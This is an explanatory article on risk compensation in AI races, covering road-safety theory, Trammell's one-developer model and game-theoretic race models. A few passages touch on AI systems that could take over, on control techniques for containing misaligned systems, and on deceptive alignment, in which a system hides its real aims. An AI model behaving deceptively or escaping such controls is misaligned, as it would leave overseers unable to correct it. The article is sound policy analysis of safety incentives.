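# Risk compensation in AI races: when better safety methods lead rivals to take more risk

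## What risk compensation is and how it could apply to an AI race

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Most research on it concerns road traffic. A driver with better brakes, for example, may go faster and brake later, and so lose some of the added protection. Since about 2021, a few political scientists and economists have asked whether the same could happen among companies or states racing to build advanced AI.

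Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds software for exploring models of AI competition, presented the worry as a puzzle. Researchers find a way for developers to align many AI systems, that is, make them act on human values, without giving up much performance. They tell every company and government that might need the method. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are just as risky as before. The method works, but companies have also used it to build systems they would earlier have thought too dangerous, because a more capable system helps them beat their rivals.

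### Peltzman's effect and Wilde's thermostat

The idea predates the terms now used for it. *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) quotes a 1938 paper in which Gibson and Crooks argued that better brakes alone would not make driving safer, because a driver soon learns the new stopping distance and keeps the same relative margin. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, a study of airbags and antilock brakes, traces the modern version to Lave and Weber in 1970.

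Risk compensation is also commonly called the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he concluded that drivers' responses, together with the safety that buyers would have demanded anyway, had cancelled virtually all the benefit of the American rules. He treated driving intensity (speed, thrills, carelessness) as something drivers want and accept risk to get. A safety device reduces the risk of driving more intensely, so drivers do more of it. How much more has to be measured. In an interview, Peltzman and Strong's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called his 1975 study primitive and said that the continuing dispute is about the size of the response in particular cases.

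Risk compensation doesn't require a mistake. A driver who knows exactly how good the new brakes are may still choose to give up some of the added safety to drive faster. Overconfidence is a separate problem, though it can make risk compensation worse. Work on alignment may lead people to think a system is safer than it is, so that they skip precautions they would otherwise take. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this a false sense of security.

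The psychologist Gerald Wilde went further than Peltzman. In *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* (1982), he argued that the accident rate ultimately depends only on the target level of risk in the population. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) explains the theory by comparison with a thermostat, which heats or cools a room until its temperature matches the setting. On Wilde's theory, drivers likewise adjust their driving until the risk they perceive matches the risk they accept. They learn of the resulting accidents after some delay, then adjust again. The delay can make the accident rate fluctuate, as a slow thermostat does with room temperature, but the average stays at the level set by the target risk.

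The same article describes a hypothetical cigarette that is half as deadly as an ordinary one. Smokers smoke twice as much, fewer of them quit, and some people who had never smoked start, so deaths from smoking rise. People then give up other unhealthy habits that they enjoy less, until the total death rate from lifestyle returns to roughly its previous level.

Risk homeostasis is the stronger claim. As Vrolix points out, Peltzman's theory allows an offset of any size. Under Wilde's theory, the offset is virtually complete in the long run, whatever the device, unless something changes how much risk people want. Wilde's theory is also harder to test, because he gives no way to measure people's target level of risk.

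The thermostat model is also harder to apply to AI than to roads. Road users learn how dangerous the roads are from regular accidents, which most of them survive. Developers in a race that could end in a single catastrophe would get no such feedback and would have to act on estimates. Peltzman's version is easier to apply because it requires only that developers believe the danger has fallen.

### Moral hazard and crowding out

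Moral hazard can also offset a safety gain. It arises when people can shift the cost of an accident onto someone else. For example, a driver with full insurance may take less care, even though the car and the road are as dangerous as before. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on technology races between states, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) attribute risk compensation to a lower chance that a given action does harm, and moral hazard to a change in who bears the harm.

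Crowding out happens when one group does more safety work and others do less as a result. If a government pays for alignment research, a company may shrink its own safety team. Guest and colleagues warn public funders that their money might replace work that corporate developers would have done. A smaller safety team would be a real loss, but it would not be evidence of risk compensation, because a company can shrink its team without building anything faster or more capable.

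### Putting numbers on the offset

The offset is the share of a safety gain that riskier behaviour cancels. Suppose a developer takes ten development steps, each producing a more capable system than the last and carrying a 2% chance of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all ten is 0.98^10, or 81.7%, so the total risk is 18.3%. If a new safety method halves the risk per step and the developer still takes ten steps, the total risk falls to 9.6%, a gain of 8.7 percentage points. However, the developer may decide to take more steps because each one is now safer.

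| Risk per step | Steps taken | Total risk | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before the method) | 10 | 18.3% | |
| 1% | 10 | 9.6% | none |
| 1% | 15 | 14.0% | partial, about 51% |
| 1% | 20 | 18.2% | almost exactly full, about 99% |
| 1% | 30 | 26.0% | more than full, about 189% |

If the developer takes fifteen steps, it loses 4.4 points of the 8.7-point reduction in total risk. At twenty steps it loses nearly all of the reduction, because two steps at 1% are almost as dangerous as one at 2%. At thirty steps the total risk is well above its original level, even though each step is half as dangerous as before. An engineer who measured only the risk per step would report a success in all four cases.

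The important measure for a race is net risk, the probability that the race ends in catastrophe after everyone has adjusted to a safety improvement. It includes the risk from every rival's steps. A safety method can still be useful when extra risk-taking fully offsets it, since the developer in the example gets twice as much development for the same danger. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the extra systems and on who bears the risk.

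Steps are a simplification, and some race models use time instead. They express risk as a hazard, the rate at which catastrophe occurs per unit of time, given that it has not happened yet. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a simple example, in which a hazard of 1% a month for a year amounts to a probability of about 11%. A faster developer may face a higher hazard each month but spend fewer months exposed to it.

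### Why rivalry might change the offset

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Eoghan Stafford and colleagues introduced the idea to writing on AI. Trager, Stafford, Dafoe and Nicholas Emery-Xu wrote a paper on the strategic implications of AI safety research in February 2021, and an early version of the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* was presented to the American Political Science Association that year. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, by Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), offered a related model as an interactive tool, and Modeling Cooperation wrote its puzzle for that tool. *Notes on risk compensation*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2024), returned to the simpler case of one developer with no rival.

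All of them start from some form of safety-performance tradeoff, the choice between a more capable or earlier system and a safer one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, connect this tradeoff with the "safety tax", the extra cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one. A curve can represent the tradeoff by showing the greatest safety a developer can reach at each level of performance. A safety breakthrough raises the curve. If a developer keeps its performance the same, its safety increases by the full amount the curve has risen, which Stafford and colleagues call the direct effect. But the developer can also compensate by moving along the new curve towards more performance and less safety.

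Risk compensation depends on restraint, meaning how far fear of an accident keeps a developer below its capability ceiling (the most it could build or deploy at the time). A developer that ignored accident risk would already be at that ceiling, so a better safety method could not lead it to take more risk by pushing capabilities further. Modeling Cooperation draws the counterintuitive conclusion that safety improvements may help most where companies care least about safety.

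A catastrophe can also harm all the rivals at once. In Jensen and colleagues' model, if a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize and every player suffers a loss. Stafford and colleagues give an early real example of this worry. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller calculated that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans, which would have destroyed the bomb's makers along with their enemies. His calculation turned out to be flawed, though some concern lasted until the first test in 1945.

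The risk of a shared catastrophe gives each rival some reason to be careful, but less than the danger warrants. In Gan's model, a failure at any one laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory considers only its own stake, and not losses to the public, when it decides how fast to go.

Guest and colleagues describe one result as a dangerous valley, which can be illustrated with invented figures. Suppose a new system is worth 10 to its developer if all goes well, while a disaster would cost the developer 100 and society as a whole 1,000. At a 20% chance of disaster, the developer expects to gain 8 and lose 20, so it holds the system back. A safety method then cuts the chance to 5%. The developer now expects to gain 9.5 and lose 5, so it deploys the system. Society expects to lose 50, which outweighs its expected gain even if it gains as much as the developer. The system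 is four times safer, but the actual risk of disaster has risen from zero to 5% because the system is now deployed. Society would benefit from deployment only if the chance of disaster were below about 1%.

The valley can occur without a rival, as long as outsiders bear some of the harm. Rivalry adds a prize for being ahead. A speeding driver arrives a few minutes early, but a small lead may win a developer a market or a state a lasting military advantage, so each bit of extra risk brings a larger gain. If every developer gets the method, each must also expect the others to speed up. Modeling Cooperation thinks that competition and a lack of regulation often enlarge the offset. But rivalry may already have pushed developers to their ceilings before the method arrives, leaving little restraint for it to erode. General reasoning about races can't settle which of these effects is larger.

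The fact that races are dangerous does not show that developers will offset safety improvements by taking more risk. Wioletta Dziuda and her co-authors have modelled a race in which each firm shifts resources from safety to speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That result concerns the level of risk and leaves open how much of a later safety improvement would be offset. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools. He may well be right, but the offset depends on what developers do once they have those tools.

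### The kinds of evidence

Researchers can use formal models to work out what rivals with stated aims would do, and so find the conditions under which an offset is partial, full or more than full. The models cannot show that those conditions hold. Their numerical inputs are often assumptions, and Gan says that his baseline describes a scenario and does not estimate any laboratory's capabilities or the risk of catastrophe.

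Field studies of drivers and racers can measure an offset among real people with their lives at stake. But drivers differ from AI companies, and an ordinary crash leaves nearly everyone else alive to learn from it. James Hedlund's review of the subject, given as a lecture on injury prevention in 2000, is some help in judging what carries over. As Vrolix summarises him, people are likely to compensate for a safety measure if they notice it, it affects them, they have a motive to change their behaviour and they are free to do so. AI developers seem to meet these conditions at least as well as drivers do. They install the safety method themselves, competition with rivals gives them a motive, and even the White House accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed.

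Experiments can show cause and effect better than most field data because researchers can change the danger and see how people's choices respond. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) often chose the unsafe option at every level of private risk, including the highest. But players in a laboratory game do not face ruin or answer to a board or military command, as decision-makers in a real race may.

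Unlike laboratory experiments, the history of nuclear weapons involves rival states and the risk of a catastrophe that both sides would have suffered. It also includes safety devices such as permissive action links, which block the launch or detonation of a warhead until the operator enters a secret code. But there are few cases, and nobody can observe how the same governments would have deployed their weapons without the devices.

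The past behavior of AI developers and governments is direct evidence about the actors in an AI race, but it is the hardest evidence to interpret. Safety methods and capabilities have improved together, so a company that deploys a stronger system after a safety advance might have done so anyway. Alignment work also makes systems more useful, as Guest and colleagues stress, so a company may deploy more widely because customers like the better product, without any change in how much danger it is willing to accept.

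## Theory: one developer with no rival

Risk compensation can occur without a race, and this case is easier to follow. In Trammell's model, outsiders do some amount of safety work, and a single developer then decides how powerful an AI system to deploy. The system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or is safe. The developer knows exactly how dangerous each choice is, but in the simplest version of the model, more safety work can still make catastrophe more likely.

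### How the developer chooses

The model has three quantities. S is the amount of safety work. C is capability, which covers both how powerful the system is and how widely the developer deploys it. The third, k, is how much better the developer thinks life without AI is than catastrophe. If catastrophe counts as zero, survival without AI is worth k and survival with AI is worth C + k. Value rises in a straight line with capability because Trammell defines one unit of capability as whatever improvement adds one unit of value for the developer.

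The probability of survival is P = exp(−C/S), where C is capability and S is accumulated safety work. Survival is certain when C is zero. Each added unit of capability multiplies the probability of survival by exp(−1/S), which gets closer to 1 as S grows. The risk depends only on the ratio of C to S, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

The developer picks C to maximise its expected value, P(C + k), which is exp(−C/S)(C + k). Differentiating with respect to C and setting the result to zero gives

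exp(−C/S) − (1/S) exp(−C/S)(C + k) = 0.

Dividing through by exp(−C/S) leaves 1 − (C + k)/S = 0, so the best choice is C = S − k. Putting that back into the survival formula gives P = exp(−(1 − k/S)). If S is smaller than k, S − k is negative, so the developer deploys nothing and everyone survives.

The effect of safety work on survival depends on the sign of k. If k is zero, the developer regards a world without AI as no better than extinction. It sets C equal to S, which fully offsets any safety work, so the chance of survival stays at exp(−1), about 37%. If k is negative, the developer regards life without AI as worse than extinction, and safety work raises the chance of survival, though never above 37%. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is more typical, safety work lowers the chance of survival.

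Suppose k = 1. At S = 1 the developer deploys nothing and survival is 100%. At S = 2 it chooses C = 1 and survival is 61%. At S = 4 it chooses C = 3 and survival is 47%, and at S = 10 it chooses C = 9 and survival is 41%. If the developer had kept C at 1 when safety work doubled from 2 to 4, survival would have risen from 61% to 78%. Instead it fell to 47%, so the increase in C offset about 178% of that gain.

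This happens because the developer weighs proportional gains against proportional losses. A small increase in capability raises the value of survival at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when the two rates are equal. Doubling S halves the rate of loss, so the developer adds capability until C + k has doubled. Since k is fixed, C must more than double. With k = 1, for example, raising S from 4 to 8 raises C from 3 to 7. The chance of survival falls because capability grows by a larger proportion than safety work.

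With k = 1, the developer's expected value rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.9 at S = 4 and 4.1 at S = 10, so by its own standards it is right to take the extra risk. But for someone who values life without AI at 10 instead of 1, expected value would fall from 10 at S = 1 to about 6.1 at S = 4.

One commenter on Trammell's post doubted that developers and safety researchers want such different things. Many safety researchers also expect huge benefits from advanced AI, and the commenter thought the two groups mostly disagree about the facts. Trammell accepted that factual disagreement could matter more, but still expected some difference in values, with people who care mainly about the next few decades more likely to work on capabilities. The offset can arise either way, because it depends on what the developer wants and believes, whether or not anyone else agrees.

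The order of events matters more. If the developer fixed its capability first and outsiders then added safety work, that work would simply make everyone safer. Trammell thinks many people picture their own contribution this way, and he finds the same assumption in a formula that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses to compare causes. If outsiders go first, the developer can respond by raising capability, cutting its own safety work, or both. The second response is crowding out, which Trammell excludes to isolate risk compensation. Real developers and researchers keep reacting to one another after some delay, so they fall somewhere between these two cases.

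### The capability ceiling

In the model so far, the developer could always gain by building a more capable system. Trammell calls this unrealistic. More capable systems cost more to build and run, so even with no danger at all, the developer would reach a point where going further wasn't worth it. Trammell therefore adds a capability ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 3 and k is still 1, so the best possible system would make a surviving world worth four times as much as one without AI. The developer follows C = S − 1 until S = 4, where C reaches the ceiling and stops rising.

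| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

With the ceiling in place, survival falls and then rises as S increases. It is lowest at S = 4, where the developer first reaches its ceiling. Beyond that point the developer can't add more capability, so all further safety work goes into survival, which rises to 69% at S = 8 and 90% at S = 30. Survival recovers slowly, returning to its S = 2 level of 61% only at S = 6 and reaching 99% only at S of about 300. A small improvement can reduce survival even when a larger one would raise it. Going from S = 2 to S = 4 lowers survival by 13 percentage points, while going from S = 2 to S = 8 raises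 it by 8.

Along the left arm of the U, safety work leads the developer to hold back less, until on the right arm it no longer holds back at all.

Trammell uses aircraft to illustrate both arms. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly in them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Airlines had little to gain by taking more risk again, because even the most reckless flying would offer passengers only a slightly cheaper ticket and a few minutes saved on the safety video. But the comparison switches measures, from the total number of crashes on the left arm, which rises because people start flying, to the risk per flight on the right arm, which falls. The total is the relevant measure for a technology that could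 cause one final catastrophe.

Trammell also compares heroin with alcohol. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable, but far fewer people use it, presumably because it is so dangerous. It is also illegal and frowned upon, but Trammell attributes that largely to the danger too. People therefore get only a small part of the enjoyment they would get from a harmless version. If heroin were as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol is, and so would eventually kill more people than alcohol does now. Alcohol already kills more people than heroin, so the offset would be well over 100%. This thought experiment is a useful illustration of strong restraint. He also expects distance from the ceiling to explain why racing drivers seem to compensate more than ordinary drivers, since a little extra speed can win a race.

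The sharp corner at S = 4 is an artefact of the simple ceiling, and Trammell finds it suspicious. He writes that making planes 1% safer wouldn't make pilots 1% more careless, but would presumably make them a little more careless. If the benefits of capability level off gradually, getting the last bit of benefit takes a huge increase in capability, and therefore in danger. A sensible developer would always stop slightly short of the full benefit. The bottom of the U is then rounded, and a little compensation continues on the right arm.

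### Safety work as a price cut

Trammell explains the result by comparing the developer to a shopper choosing between carrots, which stand for capability, and potatoes, which stand for the probability of survival. Suppose the government pays for better carrot farming and carrots become cheaper. The shopper can now afford more of both, but she may not want more potatoes. If she sees them as nearly interchangeable, she will switch to carrots and buy fewer potatoes. If she likes a fixed ratio of the two in her stew, she will spend some of the savings on potatoes.

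When S doubles, the developer can have twice the capability at the same probability of survival, so each unit of capability requires giving up half as much survival. When k is zero, the developer's value is P multiplied by C. A shopper with preferences of that form spends a fixed share of her budget on each vegetable, so she buys the same amount of potatoes when carrots get cheaper. Survival is like the potatoes and capability like the carrots, so safety work leaves survival at 37%. When k is positive, survival is worth something even without AI, so capability is no longer essential and the two become closer substitutes. The developer then responds to a higher S by adding so much capability that the probability of survival falls. In both cases, a government that funds safety work gets more capability but no improvement in survival.

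The comparison to a price cut doesn't depend on the exponential formula. It holds for any survival curve on which a safety improvement lets the developer multiply its capability by some fixed number at no extra risk. Trammell adds that all his results carry over to one such curve, P = S/(C + S). That is too strong, because on that curve the developer's best choice jumps from no AI at all to as much as it can build once S passes k. Survival still falls and then recovers, but the fall is sudden. With k = 1 and a capability ceiling of 3, survival drops from 100% to about 25% just above S = 1, then climbs to 50% at S = 3 and 90% at S = 27.

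Another commenter pointed out that some useful AI poses no threat of extinction, so the danger shouldn't begin with the first bit of capability. Trammell replied that zero on the capability scale can stand for the most capable system that is still harmless. He also gave a curve, P = 1 − C²/S, on which risk starts flat and then steepens. With k = 0, survival is two thirds for any S. With k = 1, the backfire returns in a milder form. Survival falls from 80% at S = 5 to 75% at S = 16, and never drops below 67%.

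Safety work that helps modest systems more than powerful ones gives the developer a reason to hold back, because each increase in capability then reduces the chance of survival by more. A scaling safety improvement, meaning a safety method that also makes faster or more capable development safer, has the opposite effect. Trammell argues that safety work must scale to some extent. Survival is already certain at zero capability, so no method can improve it there, and the benefit has to grow with capability over some range. He expects the benefit to shrink again near the ceiling, because the final gains in value require systems so dangerous that safety work hardly helps. The safety research in Gan's model seems to scale, since it adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later capability level.

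### Mistaken beliefs and slow responses

In Trammell's model, overconfidence lowers the chance of survival, but safety work can backfire even without it. Suppose the developer always believes there is twice as much safety work as there really is, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no ceiling, survival is 37% at S = 1 and 17% at S = 4, compared with 100% and 47% for a well-informed developer. Survival falls as S rises in both cases.

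The direction can change if the developer misjudges how much a particular improvement helps. In one example, safety work rises from 1 to 4 and k = 0, so a well-informed developer would keep survival at 37%.

- If the developer correctly sees a fourfold improvement, it raises C from 1 to 4 and survival stays at 37%.
- If it sees an eightfold improvement, it raises C to 8 and survival falls to 14%.
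- If it sees only a twofold improvement, it raises C to 2 and survival rises to 61%.

On this view, the best safety work is work that developers underrate. One commenter suggested, and Trammell agreed, that in practice it is worth telling people when they greatly overestimate how much a project has reduced risk, since the project may otherwise have done net harm, as greenwashing does.

Delay also improves safety. In the example with k = 1, raising S from 2 to 4 lifts survival to 78% while the developer stays at C = 1, and survival falls to 47% only once the developer has built and deployed the larger system. That might take months or years, and until then the danger is lower than before the improvement. The simple model can't value this delay because it has only one moment of danger. If the danger is spread over time, as in models that use a hazard, each month of delay is a month of lower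 risk, and a steady supply of new methods could keep developers from ever fully catching up.

The same delay makes the offset hard to detect. A researcher who sees no rush to deploy in the month after publishing a safety method learns very little about its long-run effect. Trammell thinks slow responses may be one reason why many studies of risk compensation have found little or none. Drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer and to change their habits. He still thinks the effect is real, and repeats the well-known argument that people would surely drive more carefully if the law banned seat belts and every steering wheel had a metal spike aimed at the driver's chest.

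His overall judgement is less alarming than the formula alone suggests. He thinks compensation should be more than full where life without the technology is much better than catastrophe and people are far below the ceiling. Elsewhere he expects it to be partial, because developers respond late and may be close to the ceiling. He takes no position on how large compensation is for AI.

### Which safety work to prefer

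Trammell concludes from the model that people who want only to raise the chance of survival should favour areas where developers will be slow to respond and methods that developers are likely to underrate. Raising S in secret would be ideal in theory, but a method generally does nothing until a developer knows about it and uses it.

He also advises making the medium-capability system that the developer already planned to deploy much safer, without doing the same for the powerful system it was holding back. Invented figures show how much this can matter. Let k = 1, and suppose the developer can deploy a medium system (C = 1) with an 80% chance of survival or a powerful system (C = 3) with a 35% chance. The medium system has an expected value of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and the powerful one 0.35 × 4 = 1.4, so the developer deploys the medium system. If a new method raises the chance of survival with the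 powerful system to 45%, that system's expected value rises to 1.8, the developer switches to it, and the chance of survival drops from 80% to 45%. If another method then raises the chance of survival with the medium system to 95%, that system's expected value rises to 1.9, the developer switches back, and the chance of survival rises from 45% to 95%.

A developer with a higher k has more to lose and reacts more strongly to changes in how hard capability or survival is to achieve, so making capability easier does more harm and making survival easier does more good. Trammell tentatively suggests that k might be higher in the United States than in China because the United States is richer. If so, scaling improvements to American systems would lead to more compensation than the same improvements to Chinese ones. He notes that the conclusion reverses if Chinese decision-makers value life without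 AI more highly.

The forum post *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium analysis* argues against some of the work that this advice favours, because it can crowd out other safety work. It argues that AI companies fund safety research until another dollar spent on it brings no more commercial benefit than a dollar spent on capabilities, so work that makes current products behave well would mostly happen anyway. Such work also prevents the visible incidents that alarm companies and governments and lead them to do more about safety, an effect the post compares to a thermostat. The post instead recommends ambitious alignment research that will matter only for later systems, policy advocacy, and research on verifying treaties.

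Trammell concedes part of this, saying that if more people are already working on medium-capability systems, work on the most capable ones is less likely to displace someone else's. Work on today's systems is therefore more likely to displace other people's work, while work on future systems is more likely to lead developers to take more risk. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

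The equilibrium post also suggests that companies should not use AI control techniques, which aim to contain systems that may be misaligned, until AI systems could otherwise take over, because earlier use might suppress useful warnings. Waiting is dangerous because, as the post acknowledges, people may be very unsure whether a given system could take over. A company that underestimated its system would have its controls off when it needed them.

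Some measures can also reduce risk without giving the developer a reason to pursue more capability. Trammell mentions policies that raise safety while capping capability, and model evaluations ("evals"), from which decision-makers can learn that a system is more dangerous than they thought.

### Is there any restraint to lose?

The main objection in the comments is that developers may not be holding back. One reader wrote that the model needs "meaningful restraint" and didn't think developers were showing it in 2024. They might never show it, and could continue at nearly full speed until they succeed or cause a disaster. Safety work would then reduce risk as usual, because developers would have no restraint to give up in response.

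Trammell largely agreed about 2024. AI systems were then neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety fears weren't holding developers far below their ceilings. But he thought this had a good chance of changing if developers became able to build systems that offered utopia at a large risk of catastrophe. In his model, when the developer is at S = 8 with a ceiling of 3, survival is 69% and any further safety work helps. If technical progress raises the ceiling to 9, the developer moves up to C = 7 and survival falls to 42%. Safety fears again hold it below its ceiling, so raising S from 8 to 10 lowers survival slightly, to 41%. A finding that developers show no restraint today would therefore be weak evidence of how they will respond to safety work on much stronger systems.

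The reader also argued that much safety research, not only evals, helps people form a shared view of how large the risks are and how far various precautions reduce them. This matters most when compensation would be strong. If everyone is holding back out of fear, the greatest danger comes from whoever is least afraid, and shared evidence makes it less likely that one developer with an unusually low estimate of the risk will press ahead alone. Trammell welcomed this point and replied that if most safety work is more like evals than like a simple increase in S, concern about compensation is a reason to keep it that way.

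The distinction makes a large difference in the model. At S = 4, the overconfident developer believes that twice as much safety work exists, so the chance of survival is 17%. Telling it the truth lowers C from 7 to 3 and raises survival to 47%. Doubling the real safety work instead, while the developer still believes there is twice as much as there is, lowers survival to 15%.

Accurate information can also make a developer less cautious. A developer that believes S is 2 when it is really 4 will choose C = 1 and have a 78% chance of survival. An accurate evaluation would lead it to choose C = 3, cutting that chance to 47%. Research can reassure people in practice too. *Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on making AI systems more transparent and easier to control, includes a checklist of ways the work might increase danger. The paper says that people might worry less about deceptive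 alignment, in which a system hides its real aims behind good behaviour, and that developers or countries might then race harder.

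## Theory: rivals who choose speed and safety once

Trammell's lone developer takes more risk because a more capable system is worth more to it. Rivals have a further reason to take risks because each wants to finish ahead of the others. In the simplest race models, every rival chooses once, at the same time, how much safety to give up for speed. Researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no rival could gain by changing only its own choice.

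### The first race model

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Later researchers reused much of its design. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each rival, where e is enmity, or how bad a team thinks it is for a rival to win. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

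Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each of n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so each team chooses that level, or complete safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, s is 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Halving enmity removes the risk, while having five teams instead of two, with enmity still at 1, raises it to 80%. If each of the two teams learns its own capability, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to make up for it.

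A small addition to Armstrong and colleagues' formula shows the effect of a better safety method, which they did not examine. Let the score be c − ts, where t is the performance a team gives up for complete safety. The equilibrium becomes s = µ/(ent), so halving t doubles s. Each team gives up as much performance as before and gets twice as much safety, so there is no risk compensation.

Suppose instead that the method adds a fixed bonus to a team's score at every level of safety. A team could keep its old score and be safer, but its rivals get the bonus too. The equilibrium is still s = µ/(en), so the whole gain goes into performance. In the same race, then, the offset can be zero or 100%, depending on what the method does.

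### Spending a breakthrough on performance

Trager and colleagues focus their safety-performance tradeoff model on better safety methods. Before a breakthrough, each company has weighed the extra chance of winning from more performance against the extra danger. If the breakthrough makes high performance less dangerous, each company has a reason to increase performance. When one moves ahead, the other has the same reason to follow, so neither gains a lasting lead, and both continue until a little more performance is again too dangerous to be worth it. Modeling Cooperation uses this reasoning to explain how a safety breakthrough can leave AI systems as risky as before.

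This happens with a scaling safety improvement while companies are below the capability ceiling. In one of Modeling Cooperation's graphs, total safety stays flat as safety gets cheaper, and starts to rise only once companies reach the ceiling. Until then, they use each small improvement to increase performance. A large improvement can therefore raise total safety where several small ones seem to have failed, because it brings companies to the ceiling with some of the gain left over for safety.

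Modeling Cooperation acknowledges that a safety improvement might also raise the ceiling by helping researchers develop new technologies, an effect the model leaves out. It expects some compensation in that case, though probably less than when companies are far below the ceiling. This could matter a good deal for AI, since alignment work often makes systems more useful as well as safer.

### A worked example with two rivals

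An invented example shows how rivals can cancel an entire safety gain by going faster. Two rivals choose speeds x1 and x2. The chance of survival is exp(−(x1 + x2)/S), where S is the amount of safety work, as in Trammell's model. Each rival's chance of winning is its share of the total speed, so a rival going twice as fast as the other wins two thirds of the time. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth L and catastrophe is worth 0, so L is 1 minus enmity.

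Rival 1's expected payoff is

exp(−(x1 + x2)/S) × (L + (1 − L) × x1/(x1 + x2)).

When both go at speed x, a little more speed raises rival 1's chance of winning at a rate of 1/(4x), and winning is worth 1 − L more than losing. The same extra speed reduces the chance of survival at a proportional rate of 1/S, and what rival 1 stands to lose is its average payoff if both survive, (1 + L)/2. It stops speeding up when

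(1 − L)/(4x) = (1 + L)/(2S), which gives x = S(1 − L)/(2(1 + L)).

Putting this speed into the survival formula gives exp(−(1 − L)/(1 + L)). This doesn't depend on S, so the chance of survival is 72% at L = 0.5 and 37% at L = 0, however much safety work there is.

When L = 0.5 and S = 6, each rival goes at speed 1 and survival is 72%. If S doubles, both rivals double their speed and survival stays at 72%. Neither benefits from the extra speed, because each still wins half the time, and each rival's expected payoff stays at 0.54. If both had stayed at speed 1, survival would have risen to 85% and each rival's expected payoff to 0.63.

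Rivalry causes all the danger in this model, because a developer on its own would win at any speed and could go so slowly that the risk almost vanished. In Trammell's model, extra capability is valuable in itself. If the two rivals also valued it for its own sake, they would speed up both to win and to gain capability, and more safety work could lower the chance of survival.

If there is a ceiling on speed, rivals keep some of the safety gain from better methods. For example, if neither rival can go faster than 2 and L = 0.5, they reach that speed at S = 12. As S increases further, survival rises, to 82% at S = 20 and 90% at S = 40.

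Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, found the same full offset with a different kind of danger. His players choose how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology, and catastrophe follows if any of them crosses an unknown threshold, so the risk depends only on the player who loosens them furthest. In his numerical example, the risk rises in a straight line as that player loosens its restrictions. If two players value winning at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, and the chance of winning depends on the cube of each player's choice, the equilibrium risk is 6.7% however steep the line is, because halving the danger of each step leads both players to loosen their restrictions twice as far.

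Polborn's model also has an equilibrium in which every player drops all restraint. Once one player has done so, another player that stays cautious loses the race without making anyone safer. A method that reduced the danger in this equilibrium would have its full effect, because the players are already taking as much risk as they can. Polborn concentrates on the safer equilibrium, citing an earlier argument that players would naturally settle on it.

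### Safety gains that rivals do not spend

Rivals in these examples choose their speed based on the percentage of their survival chance they would lose by going slightly faster. Doubling S in the two-rival example halves that percentage, so they speed up. If a safety method doesn't change the percentage, they have no reason to change their speed.

Suppose the two rivals also face a 10% chance of catastrophe that doesn't depend on their speed, perhaps from a flaw in systems already in use. With L = 0.5, overall survival is 90% of 72%, or 64%. Fixing the flaw raises survival to 72%, and neither rival goes any faster. The flaw reduced their expected payoffs by 10% at every speed, so they never had a reason to slow down because of it.

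A non-scaling improvement can work in a similar way. Let S = 12, so that both rivals go at speed 2. Suppose a new method makes the first unit of each rival's speed harmless but leaves the danger from any additional speed unchanged. Going slightly faster than 2 still reduces the chance of survival by the same proportion as before, so both rivals stay at 2 and survival rises from 72% to 85%. Modeling Cooperation lists safety insights that do not scale with performance among the ways to reduce risk in its model.

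The same principle explains the two invented methods in Armstrong and colleagues' race. If a method makes precautions lower a team's score by less, raising the score a little still reduces the team's chance of survival by the same percentage. If a method adds a bonus at every level of safety, that percentage shrinks, and teams respond by cutting precautions.

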